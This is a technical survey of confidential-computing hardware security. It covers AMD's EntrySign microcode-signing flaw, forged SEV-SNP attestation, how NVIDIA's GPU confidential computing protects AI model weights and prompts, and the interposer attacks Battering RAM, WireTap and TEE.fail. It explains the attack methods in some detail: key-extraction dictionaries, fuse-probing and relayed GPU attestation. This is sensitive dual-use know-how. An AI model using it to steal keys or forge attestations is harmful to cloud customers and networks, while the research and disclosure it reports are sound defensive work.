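AMD's use of a published example as a secret key probably followed from its mistake in choosing CMAC, though it looks like the worse mistake. Solar Designer suggests that AMD did not realise the key's secrecy would matter, or it would probably not have picked CMAC at all. A random key would have delayed the attack, perhaps by years, but the design would still have been unsound. HMAC, the keyed hash that DICE uses, would have resisted the attack even with a published key, because two messages with the same HMAC under one key give a collision in the underlying hash function.

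The researchers forged public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's. AMD also used CMAC on the contents of the patch, which allowed a second attack. The researchers could write a patch that shared its signature with something AMD had legitimately signed, so the patch would pass verification with AMD's real key.

### What the researchers demonstrated

Google's advisory of 3 February 2025, which Solar Designer reproduces, reports that the team could make arbitrary microcode patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. As proof, the team released a patch that makes RDRAND always return 4, and tested it on an EPYC server processor and a Ryzen laptop processor. The patch also sets a flag that marks the number as invalid. A properly written confidential workload checks this flag and discards the 4, so nobody could use the patch to attack it.

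AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin on 7 April 2025. That August, Nspace and spq (2025) gave a talk titled *EntrySign* at a hacker camp, about running arbitrary microcode on every generation from Zen to Zen 5.

To load a patch, an attacker needs ring 0 on the host, outside any virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* treats this requirement, and the fact that patches vanish on restart, as grounds for less alarm. For a home computer that is reasonable, since someone with ring 0 already controls nearly everything on it. (Nearly, because Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) lists a possible compromise of System Management Mode, a protected mode for firmware that the kernel normally can't enter. This broader damage has its own catalogue number, CVE-2024-36347.)

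It is much less reassuring for confidential computing, because the operator has ring 0 from the start and can reload a malicious patch after every restart. AMD's bulletin rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, and *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* (Culafi, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson called it no more urgent than any other flaw with a score of about 7. But the attackers who can exploit this flaw are the ones SEV-SNP is designed to keep out.

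Before the repair, attestation was little help in detecting forged microcode. A SEV-SNP report contains a hash of the guest's initial software but only a version number for the microcode, so a forged patch with a plausible number might go undetected.

### Repairing a check in ROM

The faulty check is part of the ROM, so AMD could not remove it from processors it had already sold. Instead, AMD issued a microcode update that replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function. But the processor reverts to the ROM's routine at every restart, and an attacker who loaded their own patch first could block AMD's update.

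AMD therefore changed the startup order. Its processors contain a smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and now ensures that the new checking routine is in place before those cores can try to load anything.

Customers get both parts in a BIOS update from the maker of their server or motherboard. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, but Google held back the details until 5 March. Before the disclosure, an Asus motherboard page had mentioned the fix by name. Tavis Ormandy, one of the five researchers, wrote on the mailing list in January that the leak was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch. When someone asked whether an attacker could get around it by going back to an older version, he was not sure yet.

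SEV-SNP customers can check for the repair themselves. The key that signs an attestation report depends on the versions of the machine's firmware and microcode. The chip derives this key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed stored in its fuses, using fewer hashes for newer versions. Since a hash cannot be reversed, code on an old version cannot calculate the signing key of a newer one. AMD raised the version number with the repair, and its bulletin tells customers to look for at least 0x18 in the relevant field on third-generation EPYC processors (code-named Milan) and at least 0x17 on the fourth generation (Genoa).

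The repair has been more complicated on ordinary machines. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update cannot fix the flaw alone. A machine with an old BIOS cannot load AMD's newer microcode, because its old checking routine does not support the new signature format. If an older Linux kernel tries to load it, the machine may fall back to the microcode that came with the BIOS. AMD now provides a last compatible version, from October 2025, for machines with an old BIOS. These machines get no later microcode fixes, even for unrelated bugs, until their owners update the BIOS. Ubuntu lists 13 Linux kernel changes that deal with the transition, several of which correct earlier ones.

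### Later attacks on the evidence of repair

A customer can trust the version number only if the seed stays secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from a Milan processor using only software. An attacker with the seed can calculate the signing key for any version, including ones AMD has not released. A dishonest host could therefore run microcode with the old check and present a valid report for the repaired version.

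Shen and Qin began with the Secure Processor's boot ROM, where they found a mistake much like EntrySign. Milan's firmware could be encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted file instead of the decrypted code, so an attacker who changes the decryption key can make the same correctly signed file decrypt to different code. AMD protected the decryption key with HMAC, but every Milan processor uses the same HMAC secret, so anyone who extracts it from one chip can authenticate any decryption key. Most wrong keys produce garbage, so they searched for one that turned the first instruction into a jump to their own code. The search took a few minutes on average.

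AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details and raised the version number, which confined attackers to the signing keys of the old version. Shen and Qin escaped that limit through the fuses. AMD had blocked software from reading the seed but not from writing to it. Blowing a fuse turns a 0 into a 1 and has no effect on a bit that is already 1. So they could blow one bit, restart the machine, see whether the derived key had changed, and go on to the next of the 256 bits. (The chip's own seed ends up as all ones, but by then the attacker has a copy of the original.)

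AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the flaw from 2021. This answer is weak because AMD had argued that the older flaw could never reach the newer keys, and Shen and Qin had shown that it could. Their result does not apply directly to the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, because the Secure Processor in those also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware.

They suggest deriving the signing key from the firmware's contents, as DICE does. But AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one version number, or let a machine prove that it could also run as an older version.

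*Mior* (2026) describes another way to forge valid SEV-SNP reports, also without physical access. A malicious host reroutes the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the Secure Processor proceeds as if it had set up protections that are not in place. Both attacks weaken the customer's evidence that a particular server is using AMD's new hash function, though neither breaks the function itself.

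### Whether a reviewer would have caught it

AMD's mistake was to use AES-CMAC as a hash function, which it was not designed to be. EntrySign exposed no weakness in AES-CMAC itself or in RSA, and both are standard algorithms. The difference between a MAC and a hash is taught in introductory cryptography, so a cryptographer who saw the design would very probably have objected, even without recognising the example key.

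Outsiders could not see how AMD's check worked, so the Google team had to reverse-engineer the update process to learn which algorithms the processor used, and extract the key from a chip. Even Red Hat, which distributes AMD's microcode, states in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over such files and in most cases just passes them on. AMD also encrypts some microcode patches, though *SKYFALL*, a later attack on AMD processors, recovers them in decrypted form.

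AMD's own engineers could read the design, so secrecy does not explain why the company missed the flaw, which went into five generations of processors over about seven years. It isn't clear whether a cryptographer at AMD approved the check or none ever reviewed it. Internal reviewers could also have noticed the example key and replaced it with a random one without fixing the underlying problem.

The Secure Processor's firmware is a partial comparison, because AMD did let outsiders examine it. According to Shen and Qin, Google and AMD audited that firmware together before SEV-SNP's release and found several vulnerabilities. After AMD published part of the source code in 2023, independent researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, some as simple as typing errors.

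## How NVIDIA extends the root of trust to AI chips

NVIDIA designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that run many large AI models. In 2023 it began shipping the Hopper-generation H100, the first GPU with its own trusted execution environment. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that NVIDIA started the research around 2019 because one customer asked for it.

GPU confidential computing depends on a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a CPU's trusted execution environment, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. So the flaws in AMD's microcode check and attestation keys endanger data on the GPU too.

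### Where the CPU's protection ends

SEV-SNP and TDX keep the key to a virtual machine's encrypted memory inside the processor, so disks, network cards and other devices cannot read that memory. To send them data, the virtual machine copies it into a shared buffer, which the host can also read. This is safe for a disk or network card because the virtual machine can encrypt the data first and the device only has to store or forward it.

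A GPU needs data in plaintext to compute on it. If only the CPU were protected, the virtual machine would have to put the model's weights and the users' prompts into the shared buffer unencrypted. From there they would travel to the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The server's operator could copy them from the buffer, tap the connection, or read the GPU's memory, which an ordinary GPU lets the host's administrators access over PCIe.

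### From a fused key to an encrypted session

NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but few specifications. Eight researchers at IBM and Ohio State University therefore worked out how the system operates from the patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, and experiments with NVIDIA's drivers, some of which are open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes their first results. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised analysis and appeared at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference.

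During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. According to the patents, only SEC2, a small security processor inside the GPU, can access this key.

On some boards, the start-up checks begin outside the GPU with Microchip's CEC1736, an off-the-shelf root of trust. This chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, whose boot ROM then checks the same firmware again. The Foundation Security Processor verifies the first code for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. That code verifies the remaining management firmware, and the GPU System Processor starts SEC2. Some firmware files come with the driver, so NVIDIA can update them easily, but they will not run without NVIDIA's signature.

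The GPU also derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware, much as DICE does. The fused device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates connect the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver and GPU establish a shared master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each engine has four keys because the operating system's kernel and ordinary programs use separate keys, and each needs one for each direction.

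The shared buffer remains, but it should now contain ciphertext. The sender encrypts the data inside protected memory and copies the result into the buffer, and the receiver decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. Each channel also has a counter that is used in the encryption and increases with every message, so the host cannot successfully resend an old message.

The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reaching it over PCIe. It also hides most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register positions on an H100. About 333,000 returned data with these protections off, compared with 1,042 with them on. NVIDIA does not document what most of these 1,042 registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them is dangerous.

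### Checking the CPU and the GPU together

A model owner who wants to release the decryption key for the weights only to a trustworthy machine needs reports from both the GPU and the CPU. The GPU's report can show that the GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware, but it does not cover the virtual machine, which holds the session keys. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine but not the GPU that will receive the weights.

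NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the procedure:

1. A program inside the virtual machine collects the CPU's and GPU's signed reports and sends them to a key broker, a server outside the machine that controls access to the decryption key.
2. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with known good measurements. The service can leave the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own verification service.
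3. If everything matches, the broker gives the program a token.
4. The program presents the token, receives the key and decrypts the model inside protected memory.

The GPU's part of the evidence contains up to 64 measurements. NVIDIA supplies the list of good values for them and the service that checks whether a certificate is still valid. A match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but the owner has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware is good. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests. Like other checks made at boot, it can miss later tampering.

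The CPU's report matters because it attests to the program that collected the GPU's report. Someone who can forge the CPU's report can therefore lie about the GPU's, and researchers who tapped server memory buses in 2025 did fake GPU attestations.

### One request from client to GPU and back

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes over an encrypted internet connection to a model on a rented server. The connection has to end inside the confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA leaves it to the application to arrange this. If the connection ends at a web server in front of the virtual machine, whoever runs that server can read the notes, whatever protection the GPU provides.

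The virtual machine decrypts the notes, and the software that serves the model turns them into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model works on. The virtual machine then encrypts the tokens and puts them into the shared buffer. A copy engine fetches them, decrypts them and writes them into the GPU's protected region, where the weights already are. The GPU calculates the answer in plaintext. A copy engine encrypts the answer, and the virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the hospital over the encrypted connection.

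| Where the notes or the answer are | Who could read them with only the CPU protected | Who could read them with the GPU protected too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the internet | Nobody between the hospital and the virtual machine | The same |
| In the virtual machine | The software running there | The same |
| In the shared buffer and on PCIe, in either direction | The host's administrators, its operating system, anyone tapping PCIe | Nobody, but the host sees sizes and timing |
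| In the GPU's memory | The host's administrators, over PCIe | The virtual machine's own programs, or someone who opens the chip package and probes it |

If the CPU were also unprotected, the host could read everything from the second row down. The weights take the same path from the virtual machine to the GPU when the server loads the model, so the last three rows apply to them too.

The software that serves the model can read the notes in every case. Confidential computing keeps out the server's owner, but the hospital still has to trust the company that wrote the software, or have somebody examine the software and check its hash.

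### What outsiders found, and what they could not check

The researchers identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a modified copy, and examined the shared memory from the host.

| Route | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and changeable headers |
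| Small memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted, but 4,096-byte transfers took visibly longer than short ones |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted, though the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Moving memory pages between CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted, but with an exposed command queue for SEC2 |
| Erasing GPU memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected "finished" signals |
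| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown |

The first of these leaks is easy to find. The driver gives the GPU a list of memory addresses for locating the command queue, and the first entry is the address of the list itself. An attacker on the host can therefore search memory page by page for one that begins with its own address. On the test machine, the page at address 16921e000 began with the number 16921e000. The attacker can then use the other entries to find every command in the queue. He can't read the commands, but he can use the headers to count them and sometimes to identify their type. He can also change the markers for the next command, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder some. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers too.

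SEC2 refuses commands without a valid signature, which limits the risk from its exposed queue. The 2025 preprint treated tampering with this queue as a way to stop the GPU from working, which an operator can do anyway by switching off the server. The 2026 paper rates it more severely, as a partial loss of integrity. The "finished" signals are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, and the researchers could not find out why.

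None of these leaks revealed model weights or prompts, but they could help an attacker work out what a machine is doing. The researchers did not demonstrate a more serious attack using the leaks, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

The gap in the last row matters more because it affects the route a thief would care about most. Weights, prompts and the programs that process them all travel through CUDA, and the parts of CUDA that handle them are closed. The researchers saw CUDA fetch suitable keys and call OpenSSL's encryption functions, so it very likely encrypts the data as NVIDIA describes. But they had to label their account of this route "reasoned speculation", although they could confirm the protection in detail on routes that carry housekeeping data.

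The researchers also could not establish which part of the GPU signs the attestation report. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but the Foundation Security Processor according to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference. They think this makes no difference to security, since users have to trust both. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2 entirely inside the chip, so nobody outside NVIDIA can watch this step.

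### What the protection leaves out

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA protects this memory with access control alone. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside, because this would be very difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A CPU's memory is on separate modules that anyone can unplug, so AMD and Intel have more reason to encrypt it.

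NVIDIA's marketing blurs this difference. In its description of confidential AI factories, NVIDIA promises "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. This is true of the virtual machine's memory on the CPU side, but a reader could easily take it to cover the GPU's memory as well.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. A curious administrator will not be probing chip packages. A government that controls the data centre might, since it can afford to destroy many chips for one copy of a valuable model. A 2024 report by the think tank RAND, as elsiejang1 summarises it, called for physical protection at the second-highest of its five security levels for model weights and noted that the H100 did not have it. (Access control also does nothing about software that flips bits in GPU memory, which researchers have demonstrated on some NVIDIA GPUs.)

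NVIDIA lists further exclusions. An operator can always refuse to run a workload or shut it down. If the software inside the virtual machine has a bug that lets users download the weights, attestation will still correctly report that the expected software is running, because the bug is part of that software.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100, which is not enough for the largest models. NVIDIA later added a mode for several GPUs, but left the traffic between them over NVLink, its fast GPU connection, unencrypted for speed, so anyone who could tap those links could read it.

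Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink, and NVIDIA supports the feature on up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. Blackwell was also meant to let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, with hardware encrypting everything on PCIe. This would remove the shared buffer and the need to decide how to protect each kind of data separately, the source of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. But as of NVIDIA driver version 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still used the shared buffer. Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

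VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This does not necessarily mean that the memory is encrypted too. The CPUs are NVIDIA's own, and according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, a company representative told reporters that their built-in confidential computing makes a rack-sized trusted environment possible. Customers of this system no longer depend on AMD's or Intel's security, but they depend on NVIDIA for nearly everything.

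On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for AI developers who rent whole servers and want to manage all the software themselves. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a previous-generation rack-sized system, and to smaller Rubin servers with Intel-compatible processors.

Most of the performance figures come from companies that sell the technology:

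| Hardware and task | Reported cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell B300, answering requests with a large Qwen model | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA, vendor figure |
| Two Blackwell systems, answering requests | 13% to 27% less throughput, single digits after a fix | Yin and Wang, vendor figure |
| Hopper, most requests in a 2024 study | Under 7% | mohakchugh |
| Hopper, training spread over several GPUs | Up to 41 times slower | mohakchugh |

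NVIDIA claims that confidential computing delivers up to 98% of normal performance, but in its table the result falls to 92.5% with 128 simultaneous requests and short prompts. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, found that the GPU itself calculates at 99.8% of its normal speed and that the slowdown comes from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Their fix hands some of this copying to a separate worker thread. NVIDIA ran its tests on software with a similar change, which probably explains much of the disagreement between its results and theirs.

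The Hopper figures come from studies compared in *GPU Confidential Computing*, a personal blog post by mohakchugh. Training across several GPUs slows down far more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which they had to encrypt in transit on Hopper. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises only performance "comparable to unencrypted models".

### Google, Amazon and AMD chips

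Other AI chips offer less, at least as of early 2026, when elsiejang1 surveyed their public documentation. Newer versions may differ.

| Chip | Protection on the chip | What else the model's owner relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper and later | Trusted execution environment, attestation | The CPU's trusted execution environment |
| AMD Instinct | No trusted execution environment | An encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine |
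| Google TPU v7 | Root of trust and secure boot, no trusted execution environment | Google's controls, and confidential virtual machines on the CPU |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No trusted execution environment | Amazon's Nitro system, which isolates servers and attests to their software before they decrypt weights |

A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and said that more demand might lead the company to add it to its plans. Google and Amazon customers who want confidential computing can rent NVIDIA GPUs from those companies instead.

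The survey is a little unfair to NVIDIA's competitors. It faults Google's and Amazon's chips for lacking memory encryption, but the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either, as elsiejang1 notes elsewhere in the post. It also treats AMD's encrypted link as a weaker substitute for NVIDIA's approach, although NVIDIA plans to replace the shared buffer with the same kind of link. AMD's real disadvantage is in the GPU itself, which, according to the survey, has no equivalent of NVIDIA's protected region.

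If an accelerator doesn't support confidential computing, a company can have a CPU's trusted execution environment supervise it. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described such a design in June 2025 and admitted that it was not completely secure.

The differences matter because the largest AI developers no longer use one kind of chip. Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon hardware, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals for AMD's GPUs and for custom chips from Broadcom. Each design has its own boot code, firmware, drivers and way of storing keys, so each has to be examined separately. Eight researchers who studied one type of NVIDIA chip could not see how it handles the weights.

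Variety often makes a system safer by limiting the damage from any one flaw, as Estonia learned from its identity cards, but it is a poor way to keep a model secret. Every kind of chip that runs the model needs the complete weights, so a thief only has to compromise one of them. A developer could restrict its most sensitive models to the best-protected chips, but this gets harder to maintain as demand for computing grows. Common standards such as SPDM and shared root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra reduce the number of parts that need separate review.

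### Outside review, and what AI developers use

In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at a USENIX conference, Egan (2025) argued that chipmakers and cloud companies were designing these protections "with limited input from the broader security community". She asked security experts to work on attestation, key management, connections between chips, and protecting accelerator memory. Egan works at the venture firm Deep Science Ventures, where she looks for business opportunities in new hardware, so she has an interest in finding gaps.

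The evidence mostly supports her. Two years after NVIDIA's design went on sale, researchers had to piece it together from patents, and the H100's unencrypted memory is on her list. But academics had published designs for confidential GPUs in 2018 and 2019, before NVIDIA had a product, and NVIDIA uses standard encryption and has opened part of its driver code. Outsiders can comment on those parts, though their comments on the rest come after the chips have shipped, when NVIDIA can still change the firmware and drivers but not the silicon.

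It is hard to tell how much the leading AI developers use any of this. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators. Google DeepMind's safety framework, published that month, listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest level of security, but Google's TPUs still lacked confidential computing more than a year later. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs is a set of design principles. None of the three companies confirms in these documents that it serves its main models this way.

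There is better evidence that the feature is available. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. The AI developer Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service, according to Sina.

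## Memory-bus attacks on Intel and AMD servers in 2025

A server's processor exchanges signals with removable memory modules over the memory bus. Anyone who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot and can record or alter those signals. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that used interposers against Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments. Battering RAM and WireTap work on DDR4, an older generation of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current one. TEE.fail also let the researchers pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the workload with no protection.

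### How servers encrypt memory

AES circuits in the processor's memory controllers encrypt data sent to the memory modules and decrypt it when it returns. Data inside the processor, including its caches, is in plaintext because, as Asad and colleagues explain, encrypting the caches would make them far too slow. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a separate key for each virtual machine. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment older than TDX, protects parts of programs, called enclaves. It uses one memory key for all enclaves.

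Servers use AES-XTS or a close relative, which encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks:

`ciphertext = E(plaintext ⊕ T) ⊕ T`

E is AES under the memory key. T, the tweak, is a number that the controller calculates from the block's physical address, so equal values at different addresses have different ciphertexts. But T never changes for a given address, so writing the same value there twice under the same key gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

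Intel's first SGX processors, made for PCs, used a tweak that changed with every write. They also kept counters so that they could detect when someone put an old ciphertext back. Since an attacker could put an old counter back too, Intel protected the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top level stayed on the chip. Reading one block could therefore require fetching several levels of the tree as well.

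*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree for servers. Each additional level of the tree protects eight times as much memory, but also takes up memory and slows every program that uses SGX heavily. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, puts the limit on protected memory at 128 MB with the tree and 512 GB without it. Achieving that 4,096-fold increase with the tree would have taken four more levels. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each access.

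Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in a table that the server design has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. It does protect confidentiality, but a footnote limits this to attackers who see the ciphertext once, "and not while the system is changing the data". This protection doesn't cover an interposer, which captures the encrypted data every time it changes.

### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

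Suppose a program writes six numbers to one address while an attacker records the ciphertexts. (The ciphertexts in this table are made up, and much shorter than real ones.)

| Write | Number | Ciphertext on a server | Ciphertext if the tweak changed each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 7c | 7c |
| 2 | 5 | e1 | 3a |
| 3 | 0 | 7c | b8 |
| 4 | 5 | e1 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 7c | 4d |
| 6 | 9 | 2f | d6 |

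On the server, the attacker can see that the first, third and fifth numbers are equal. If he knows that the program starts by clearing the memory to 0, he can tell that all three are 0. If he can get the program to write other numbers he knows, he can build a dictionary and look up the rest. He learns nothing from the last column.

An attacker can build a useful dictionary only if the program writes values from a short list, because a random 16-byte block will practically never repeat. But a lot of cryptographic code processes a secret key a few bits at a time, so each piece has only a few possible values.

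An attacker who can also change the memory can put 7c back after the second write. The processor then decrypts it without an error and reads 0 instead of 5.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM's interposer for less than €50, according to KU Leuven. The interposer alters the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel had anticipated such aliases, and its server version of SGX checks for them when the machine starts. But the interposer can start redirecting addresses after that check is over.

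With an alias, an attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext and put it back later. Because all SGX enclaves on a server share one key, the ciphertext also decrypts inside the attacker's own enclave if it is at the same address. Intel (2025) acknowledges that Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. The attack also works against AMD's SEV.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which uses an interposer that reads memory-bus traffic without altering it. They built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, SecurityWeek reports. They slowed the bus enough for their equipment to record the traffic, forced the enclave's data out of the processor's cache, and recovered the key that signs the machine's SGX attestation reports.

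A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says this took under 45 minutes. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses trusted execution environments. The post adds that the WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, and received the network's secret seed.

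### TEE.fail

The WireTap researchers then moved on to DDR5 and disclosed the TEE.fail attack on 28 October 2025 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. The researchers did it for less than $1,000, with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.

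The equipment could record only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels, to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module, then changed the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted on the module they were recording. They also flushed the processor's caches to force the data onto the bus, and paused the protected code at precise moments. An attacker therefore needs physical access and control of the server's operating system, both of which the server's operator has.

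The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies one such key for each machine. An enclave written by Intel holds this key and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the reports that customers receive.

The enclave signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the one-time secret number k can calculate the private key, as in EUCLEAK. To compute a signature, the code multiplies a point on the elliptic curve by k, a few bits at a time. It first fills a table with the result for every possible value of those bits (16 entries for four bits, for example), then looks up the entry for each part of k. The researchers made a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, watched which one appeared at each step, and recovered k from a single signature.

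They took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's verification gives only to machines with all current security updates. They could then use the key to sign an attestation report for any software on any computer. According to the Ritual employee's post, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged TDX report passed as UpToDate despite containing nonsensical measurements. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

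Protecting the attestation keys better would not have been enough to secure Secret Network. The computers that run the network, called validators, all share one master key. The researchers used their interposer to take a private key directly from one node's enclave, which let them obtain the master key without forging an attestation report.

AMD's newest EPYC processors, based on Zen 5, have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced because a malicious host could run the same dictionary attack in software by repeatedly reading a guest's encrypted memory. With the feature on, the memory controller no longer gives the host the ciphertext, but the ciphertext still travels over the bus, where an interposer can record it. Chuang and colleagues extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a SEV-SNP guest, even though OpenSSL was using constant-time code. Such code prevents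 timing leaks but does not stop equal values from having equal ciphertexts.

(The blog essay *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) says TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD. The researchers report this only for Intel.)

### Passing off another computer's GPU

A GPU's attestation report does not show which server the GPU is in. To learn that, a customer relies on the program that fetched the report from inside the virtual machine, and on the CPU's attestation report to show that nobody has altered the program.

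An attacker with a stolen Intel key can alter the program and sign a CPU report containing the original program's hash. When the customer sends a nonce, the altered program forwards it to a genuine confidential GPU in another computer and returns the signed answer. All the signatures are valid and fresh, so the customer releases the model weights or prompts to a machine that does not protect them.

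Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running software under TDX. They ran two applications without protection, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end for a language model, and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did not have to break NVIDIA's hardware, because NVIDIA's design depends on the CPU's report. A leaked CPU key therefore undermines both CPU and GPU attestation.

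### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel replied that physical attacks like these are outside the scope of AES-XTS memory encryption's protection, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so affected processors will remain exposed to these attacks.

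This exclusion predates the attacks, since Intel said much the same in a 2021 paper. But according to Intel's table, SGX on PCs protected the integrity and freshness of memory against hardware attacks, and Intel gave this up to make SGX work on servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, therefore goes too far in saying that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks.

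Excluding physical attacks is harder to reconcile with what the vendors are selling. The 2021 paper introduces its design by describing cloud companies that want to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) likewise describes the technology as a way to stop the cloud provider from seeing a computation. Because the provider owns the building, a threat model without physical access omits much of what the provider could do.

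The exclusion is still mostly tolerable for customers of Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whose data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks that leave an outsider little chance of attaching anything to a memory module. The encryption still protects against other customers, hackers who break in over the network, and administrators who never enter the building. However, a dishonest technician or a government with legal power over the provider could get in.

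An attacker can also use TEE.fail to take a key from a server he bought himself and impersonate other servers with it. The Ritual employee writes that Google's attestation reports for TDX contain no signature from Google tying the machine to its data centres. The attacker can run Google's published firmware in a basement lab and get a report that looks the same as one from Google, so the guards at the data centre don't protect a customer who checks only that Intel's signature is valid.

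Decentralised networks are more at risk. Many let anyone contribute a server from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report, and then give that server the network's secrets. The operator owns the hardware and has as much time as he likes to attack it. He is the main threat to these networks, but the vendors don't claim to protect against him. Networks that choose their operators are also exposed. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month, admits only machines on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

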